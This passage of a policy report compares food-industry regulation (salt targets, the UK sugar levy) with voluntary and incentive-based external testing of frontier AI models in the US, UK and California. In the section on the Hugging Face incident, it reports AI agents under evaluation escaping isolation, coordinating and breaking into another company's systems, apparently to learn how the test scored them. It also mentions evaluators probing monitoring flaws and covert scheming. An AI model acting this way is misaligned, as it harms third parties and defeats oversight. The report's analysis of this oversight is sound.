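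The FSA monitored the programme by tracking the salt content of products and measuring sodium in urine collected over 24 hours from a random sample of adults. The urine test picks up salt from every source, so no company could improve the result by reporting selectively. The FSA published the results, and ministers repeatedly threatened to make the targets compulsory if companies did not comply.

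*Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015) reports that the average adult's salt intake fell by 15%, from 9.5 grams a day in 2003 to 8.1 grams in 2011. The salt in bread, the largest source in the British diet, fell by 20% between 2001 and 2011. All three authors had ties to Consensus Action on Salt and Health, a campaign group that helped design the programme, so they had an interest in presenting it as a success. However, *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) used a different survey and also found a steady decline, of 0.175 grams a day each year between 2003 and 2007. Neither result proves that the targets caused the decline. The whole country was in the programme, so there was no comparison group, and the FSA was also running a public campaign against salt.

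Pressure on companies weakened after 2010, when the government moved nutrition policy from the FSA to the Department of Health. According to MacGregor and colleagues, Lansley wanted to scrap the targets for 2012. He kept them after lobbying but refused to set new ones for 2014, and he let companies report progress in their own way. Some companies missed the 2012 targets and faced little consequence. The government did not publish new targets until 2014, after Lansley left the department.

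Sustain's *Decline in sodium to be taken with a pinch of salt?* gives average salt intake as 8.1 grams a day in 2011 and 8.0 grams in 2014, which suggests that progress had nearly stopped. A statistical analysis of the urine surveys found that intake was still falling, but more slowly. The annual fall in daily intake went from 0.20 grams before 2011 to 0.11 grams afterwards among men, and from 0.12 grams to 0.07 among women. The researchers estimated that the slower decline had led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018.

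That estimate assumes that salt intake would have kept falling at the old rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, the physiologist Alun Hughes calls this assumption plausible but impossible to verify. The nutritionist Tom Sanders suggests that many people's dislike of unsalted food could also explain the slowdown. Companies may also have made the easy cuts first. The main analysis had only two surveys from after the change, in 2011 and 2014. Weaker pressure plausibly slowed progress, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the slowdown it caused.

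The salt targets the government published in 2014 expired at the end of 2017, and in mid-2019 Britain had no active salt strategy. The government later set targets for 2024. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* cites a fall in salt intake of 1.0 gram a day between 2000 and 2018. This is less than the 1.4 grams that MacGregor and colleagues report for 2003 to 2011 alone, so either some of the gain was lost or the surveys are not fully comparable.

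### A tax that companies can avoid

The government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay it on drinks with added sugar. At first they paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams. Pure fruit juice and drinks that were at least 75% milk were exempt, as were companies that sold less than a million litres a year in the UK.

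Most countries that tax sugary drinks want to raise the price so that people buy fewer of them. The British government wanted companies to change their recipes, and it gave them two years to do so before the tax took effect. The tax rises in tiers with sugar content, which gives companies a reason to cut sugar. At the rates that apply from April 2026, a company that sells 10 million litres a year of a lemonade with 10 grams of sugar per 100 ml would owe £2.78 million a year. It would owe £2.08 million if it cut the sugar to 7 grams and nothing if it cut it to 4.9 grams, so cutting further would save it no more tax.

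*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) examined how companies responded to the levy. Its analysis of sugar used 209,637 observations of drinks from the websites of three supermarkets, taken on 85 dates between September 2015 and February 2019. It extended the trend from before the announcement to estimate what would have happened without the levy, and compared this estimate with what did happen. It repeated the analysis for exempt juices and milk drinks, because a similar change in those drinks would have suggested that something other than the levy was responsible.

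Before the announcement, 51.7% of the drinks that the levy could cover had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. By February 2019, 15.4% did. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the share of drinks above 5 grams differed from the earlier trend.

| Date | Drinks the levy could cover | Exempt drinks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days after the announcement | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| 50 days before the levy began | −19.5 | −5.8 |
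| 50 days after the levy began | −30.7 | −6.9 |
| February 2019 | −33.8 | −7.9 |

More than half of the change came before any company owed tax, so the notice period seems to have worked as the government intended. Supermarkets had already been cutting sugar in their own-brand drinks, and by February 2019 the share of those drinks above 5 grams was only 9.4 percentage points below its earlier trend, compared with 43.5 points for branded drinks.

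The table also gives a reason to treat the headline figure with some caution. Scarborough and colleagues found little evidence that the levy affected exempt drinks, yet the share of those drinks above 5 grams also fell below its earlier trend. Subtracting that fall would leave an effect of about 26 points. The researchers did not subtract it because they used exempt drinks only as a check, and makers of exempt drinks may have been reacting to the levy too. A larger weakness is that the researchers projected the trend for almost three years from only about six months of data before the announcement. Even so, such a large change, which accelerated just before the levy began, is hard to explain without the levy.

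The study counted products on sale, so it doesn't show how much sugar people drank. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research body, cites evidence that the levy cut the calories people bought in soft drinks by about 18 per person per day. Around 80% of this reduction came from changes to recipes, and the rest from shoppers switching drinks. Companies also passed some of the cost on to shoppers. Scarborough and colleagues found that prices rose by 7.5p a litre for drinks in the top tier, or 31% of the levy, and by 3.6p for untaxed drinks in the categories they studied.

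Many companies cut the sugar in their drinks to just below the levy's threshold of 5 grams per 100 ml. Drinks with 4.5 to 5 grams rose from 2% of the volume of soft drinks people bought to take home before the levy to 10% afterwards. The government has responded by lowering the threshold to 4.5 grams from 1 January 2028, when the levy will also start to cover milk drinks and milk substitutes with added sugar. It published draft legislation for these changes in July 2026, with HMRC's *Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026). In *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, it promised to make no other changes to the levy during this Parliament, so that companies could plan their investments.

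The original thresholds apply until 2028, but the rates are higher. *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, the government's guidance, lists the rates as £2.08 and £2.78 per 10 litres from 1 April 2026. They rise every year to make up for past inflation and keep pace with new inflation.

The IFS expects the 2028 changes to cut purchases by only 0.3 calories per person per day. A company whose drink has 4.9 grams of sugar can avoid the tax by removing half a gram. The price then stays the same, so shoppers have no new reason to choose a diet version. Changing recipes could therefore reduce sugar by less than keeping them and letting prices rise.

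### Legal limits

In Saunders' terms, the levy sets a price, whereas a legal limit on an ingredient is a true mandate. NutraIngredients' *Failure of industry-led salt reduction policy led to increased CVD deaths* (2019) lists six European countries with mandatory salt limits for bread: Belgium, Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, the Netherlands and Portugal. Governments have also set legal limits on trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease and form when manufacturers partly harden vegetable oil. Denmark limited them to 2 grams per 100 grams of fat in 2003, while England later relied on a pledge under the Responsibility Deal.

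A limit on salt in bread becomes compulsion if inspectors can take the bread off sale as well as fine the baker. With or without that power, the limit applies to every baker, which removes the free riding that weakened the Responsibility Deal. Like the levy, however, it gives companies no reason to reduce salt below the limit.

Regulators also need to know more to set a limit than to ask for a pledge. Salt in meat products helps prevent the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, so a limit that is too low could make food dangerous. MacGregor and colleagues complain that the Department of Health would not pay for research into how much salt is enough. A limit also hurts shoppers who liked the old recipe, because they can no longer buy it.

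Unlike the evidence on the levy, the evidence on Portugal's law comes from a simulation. Goiana-da-Silva, Cruz-e-Silva and colleagues (2022) estimated the law's effect on health in *Modeling the health impact of legislation to limit the salt content of bread in Portugal*. Their results depend on assumptions about how salt in bread affects disease, so they cannot confirm that the law made people healthier.

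### Comparing the rungs

Scarborough and colleagues suggest that taxes like the levy may change companies' behaviour more than voluntary schemes do. Average sugar in the drinks that the levy could cover fell by 2.13 grams per 100 ml, or 38% of its level in late 2015. The voluntary British salt programme cut salt in commonly eaten foods by 7% between 2006 and 2011, and a voluntary campaign in Austria raised the number of drinks below its sugar threshold by 13% over seven years.

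The estimate for the levy alone is plausibly causal, because the researchers could check it against an earlier trend and exempt products. The comparison with voluntary schemes doesn't support a causal conclusion, because those schemes covered different ingredients and foods. Sugar in soft drinks was probably an easier target than salt. Diet drinks already made up 62% of soft drinks sold before the levy, so companies knew many customers would accept sweeteners. Salt preserves food as well as flavouring it, and is harder to replace.

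The salt programme before and after 2010 offers a closer comparison, because the ingredient and the country stayed the same. But the government changed the body in charge, the targets, the reporting and the threat of legislation at about the same time. The data therefore cannot show which change mattered most, or whether public monitoring would have worked without the threat.

Food companies did not always prefer voluntary targets to regulation. According to MacGregor and colleagues, companies said they were willing to cut salt if their main competitors had to as well. In South Africa, some of the global companies that operated under voluntary targets in Britain chose regulation instead.

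## Voluntary commitments and testing agreements in the United States and Britain

Like food companies, AI developers worry about moving before their competitors do. Even so, the American and British governments have relied mostly on developers' promises of outside testing since 2023, and a developer can break its promise at any time.

### Promises of outside testing, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it could do or help someone do. The companies agreed to look at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking ability, and wider risks to society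 and national security.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier (GPT-4 and Claude 2, among others). A company still catching up with GPT-4 could therefore train its own most dangerous model yet without being committed to any testing. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's previous best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

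At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies made another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments center on safety frameworks, documents in which companies explain how they will manage the risks of their most capable models. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford) lists companies that published or updated frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Each company writes its own framework, so it has a lot of say over what role outsiders play.

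Testing agreements with governments are more specific because they name the evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) that let its staff test their models directly. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the leading developers were making their models available to CAISI by May 2026. UK AISI also tests models before release on a voluntary basis. A briefing from the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the British government's role as more institutionalised than the American one.

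### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, external red-teaming was one indicator, and red-teaming that covered every listed risk was another. They then searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

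The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Extra time is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices were closer to the commitments. If those practices came before the commitments, signing may have changed little, as with most of the food industry's pledges.

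Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two of the three available points. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the scores, because the average could not exceed 20.8% when eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They averaged 34.4%, and eight scored zero.

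Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk on the list. Their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute also made them the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government.

The 53.3% is best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm from company documents. A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some high scores are also misleading. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues propose that signatories of any future commitments publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did about each one and whether they would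 have done it anyway.

### What a government test can add

In 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had decided to give access only to selected organisations rather than release the model generally. UK AISI found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take people 20 hours. Some people had dismissed Anthropic's caution as a publicity stunt, so confirmation from a body that does not sell AI models was useful.

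The decision to hold Mythos back was still Anthropic's. By June it had given another 150 organisations access, according to Fortune (2026). A voluntary agreement gives UK AISI no power to stop a company that gets the same result from releasing its model to everyone.

Ball and Frazier are more concerned about the period between a test and a release. AI developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before hospitals, small businesses and local governments have a chance to prepare. Ball and Frazier proposed that developers give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could use an emergency fund to help likely victims find and fix weaknesses. They doubt that the president could compel companies to submit models, but they think companies would agree, because a developer that skipped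 the test would take much of the blame if attacks followed, especially if it had released the model days before an election.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary four-step framework for testing models before release.

1. National security agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models count as a "covered frontier model".
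2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

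The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no minimum gap between release to partners and release to the public. It also sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still meet its terms.

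A draft from May had allowed a longer period of up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) highlighted the same change in its headline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order.

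The order also rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press reports that both the draft and the final order forbid this approach. The clause only limits what agencies can do under this part of the order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

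The government therefore has no veto over a launch, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, and participating developers decide when to release. Companies that decline to take part face no penalty, but Levi and colleagues say they may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for other companies' models.

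The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, which is a larger gap. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help a beginner make a pathogen, although the list that companies accepted in 2023 included biological threats.

Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents. It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a meeting with industry was planned for the next day. The framework was still unpublished around 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

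Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but not the terms on which companies take part. Unless those terms are published, the public cannot tell how much access the government gets or what happens when a model does alarmingly well on the tests. Britain's salt-reduction programme was also voluntary, but its targets and results were public.

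### The Hugging Face incident and the promises that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

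The incident exposed a weakness in testing models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the models it uses internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, working inside the company. Still, the June order does have this weakness, because a developer could have a serious accident months before giving the government the full 30 days.

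In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His proposals included embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to hosting them with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also host independent evaluators with "employee-like access".

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

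- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Under the AI Accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The audit need not include tests of the models, so a company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as the company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor.

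Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of its message to companies as "police yourselves". The Accord also covers fewer companies than the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

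The Accord's signatories agreed to deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Companies could therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are in place.

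### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI had tried a version of embedded evaluation before Altman's promise. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

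The terms of access have varied a great deal since then.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Two people for three weeks | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
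| Limits | Escorted on site, using OpenAI's devices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Publication | A broad summary; no right to disclose redactions | No company veto over findings; METR can publicly challenge redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

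Anthropic announced METR's access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It reserves these terms for the highest of three tiers it is developing. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the other two. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could keep its findings from the public.

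METR had also been separately reviewing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about 11 weeks, it examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed AI caused much of the increase, though its researchers disagreed on some points. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

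Readers of that assessment know METR's conclusion and roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but they cannot check most of the reasoning. This is still an improvement on the summer's pilot at OpenAI, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. The assessment suggests that giving evaluators deeper access does not necessarily give the public more information, because the evidence most important for judging a risk may also be a valuable trade secret.

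OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

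Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

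The restrictions on employees matter because staff can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors good choices and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as keeping its promises under the Accord, which requires much less, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

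Both companies still choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that developers give it access and free use of their models, and that some of the free use goes toward its own research. Anthropic has a larger arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. With that much invested alongside Anthropic, Accenture has something to lose by displeasing it.

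Evaluators also need some influence over what the company does next. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if findings have little effect on development decisions. None of the published terms in the table gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or delay a release.

### Whether competition erodes promises

Voluntary schemes can start quickly. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access about a month after Amodei's essay, much faster than a legislature could write and pass a law. Voluntary schemes are also easier to correct than laws. Wildeford points out that nobody has much experience regulating AI, and that a badly designed rule can do lasting damage. His example is the American law on environmental reviews, which was meant to protect the environment but has held up clean energy projects for years.

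Voluntary commitments can also become legal standards. Early airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily, and these later formed the basis of federal regulation. A common practice may become a standard even without a new law, because judges often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers start hosting embedded evaluators, a developer that refuses could find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

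Competition is the main reason to doubt that promises will last. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and both promise a 30-day government test. If one breaks its promise, it can launch a month earlier, while the other bears the cost of the test and loses customers. Each therefore has a reason to skip the test, even if both would prefer everyone to be tested. Developers also lose more progress by waiting as development speeds up. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the company now loses about twice as much progress from a month's delay as it would have a year earlier.

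Wildeford points to Google as a company that broke its word, promising in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropping the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. That promise concerned the uses of AI, and the evidence that commitments to outside testing have eroded is less direct. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Competition seems to have narrowed the terms of access without making either company abandon its pledge.

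Public pressure, however, can strengthen voluntary testing agreements. After the Hugging Face incident had made AI safety a prominent public issue, talks between Anthropic and evaluators became more open in October, and METR got better publication rights at Anthropic than it had in its summer pilot at OpenAI. Wildeford accepts that attention from governments and the public can hold companies to their commitments, but says it may fade once news coverage does. He adds that airlines had decades to turn promises into standards, whereas AI changes within a few years and a single failure could be catastrophic.

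Companies may also keep a promise because they fear that a law will replace it. Ball and Frazier tell developers that a voluntary framework is the best way to keep a mandatory one "off the table". This is also a reason for the public to be wary, since promises can delay regulation, as some food pledges did. Ministers backed Britain's salt targets with a threat to legislate, but the Accord contains only a mild version of that threat: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The June order weakens the threat further by ruling out mandatory licensing under the framework before anyone knows whether the voluntary version works.

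## Legal and financial rewards for evaluation, with California's SB 813 as the main case

Governments can leave external evaluation voluntary and reward AI developers that undergo it. This approach corresponds to the incentives rung of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' ladder. The reward could be more favorable treatment in court, a government contract, a tax credit or cheaper insurance. California's SB 813 originally offered strong legal protection, but very little of it remained when the bill became law.

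### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 regulates who may sell an audit, and SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise seek a higher, optional status as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 does not make engaging an IVO or undergoing an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

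From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will make it illegal to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. To register, an auditor mostly has to give the agency information, such as its certifications, services and written procedures. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, auditors may not check their own earlier work or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Every audit report must cover the results, the fixes for any deficiencies, the limits of the audit, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

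One safeguard was weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they could ask the company for a job as soon as the audit ends.

SB 813 lets auditors apply to the agency for designation as IVOs. An applicant must show that it has enough technical experts and explain which benchmarks and methods it would use. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

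Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. The law does not require it to report what it found at any developer, so Californians may not learn how particular models performed.

A covered audit need not involve testing a model. The law defines it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the previous version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the audit would have assessed whether the AI system or model itself met the minimum legal requirements for safety, reliability and security. IVOs must be able to assess a model's risks, so some will presumably test models, but a developer could pass a covered audit based on its paperwork and procedures alone.

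### The order of 18 September

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the agency's deadline for publishing IVO criteria from 1 January 2028, the date set by SB 813, to 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the new date for key work on the auditor registry, 13 months before the date in AB 1405. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

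The order also asked state officials and outside experts to consider four stronger measures, which TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists:

- IVOs that work inside frontier companies and audit them regularly;
- verification of the safety documents that companies file with the state, under standards that an IVO considers adequate;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep checking;
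- a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

The order imposed none of these on developers. The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would replace the voluntary system with a compulsory one. Under the plan described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke, and that the experts want California itself to consider assigning evaluations to auditors.

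These proposals need legislation, and lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention audits in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### From a shield to a piece of evidence

The legal reward in SB 813 changed several times. The first version as an AI bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage would have had a complete defence if the model was certified when the injury happened. Under a later draft, certified developers would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise.

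By January 2026, the bill instead proposed a state commission and IVOs, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI, sponsored it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists no benefit in court in its summary of the June version, and technology trade associations still opposed the bill. The legislature then dropped the commission and added the clause that is now law.

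| Version | What the developer gets | What the injured person can do |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | An affirmative defence: proof of certification defeats the claim | Dispute the certification |
| Later draft | A rebuttable presumption: the court starts by assuming reasonable care | Prove that the developer was careless |
| Enacted law | The audit counts as relevant evidence | Argue the case as usual, and answer the evidence of the audit |

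When someone claims that the development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm, the enacted clause makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's analysis, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The clause that lets a developer offer an audit as evidence of its care seems to be worth little. Courts generally admit evidence that bears on whether a defendant was careful, so a developer could probably have offered the audit without the clause. The clause requires only that the audit follow a standard identified under the law, not that an IVO do it, so a developer might get the same benefit from an ordinary auditor. An audit can also help an injured person's case if it found a fault that the developer didn't fix.

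Newsom signed SB 813 without the proposed liability shield for developers. Some commentary still describes the bill as having failed. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, for example, says it would have shielded developers from liability but failed this session.

Connecticut's scheme is smaller than California's but may offer developers a larger reward. According to the AI Frontiers essay, a state law from spring 2026 created a multi-year pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help companies in court without shielding them entirely. If so, developers in Connecticut must earn a certificate to benefit, whereas those in California need only have had an audit. The cap also makes IVOs easier for officials to supervise, although a developer could still look for the most lenient one.

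### Contracts and tax credits

A government that buys AI can require its suppliers to undergo outside evaluation. Developers can refuse, so the government's leverage depends on how much they want the contract. A state that accounts for 1% of a developer's sales has little leverage if the evaluation would also delay releases to the developer's other customers. The requirement also covers only what the government buys, so it would miss a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

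California has begun to set conditions on its AI purchases, but they don't require outside evaluation. In March 2026, Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26 gave two departments 120 days to recommend certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest. Vendors would attest to and explain their own policies, which they could do without letting anyone examine a model. Once independent verification organizations (IVOs) exist, the state could ask for a report from one instead.

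Tax credits can reward developers or their customers. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes both, along with awards and priority for government contracts. He calls these rewards catalytic because he hopes they will change the culture of AI companies as well as their budgets. His model for the developers' credit is the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit shifted some of their spending towards this research.

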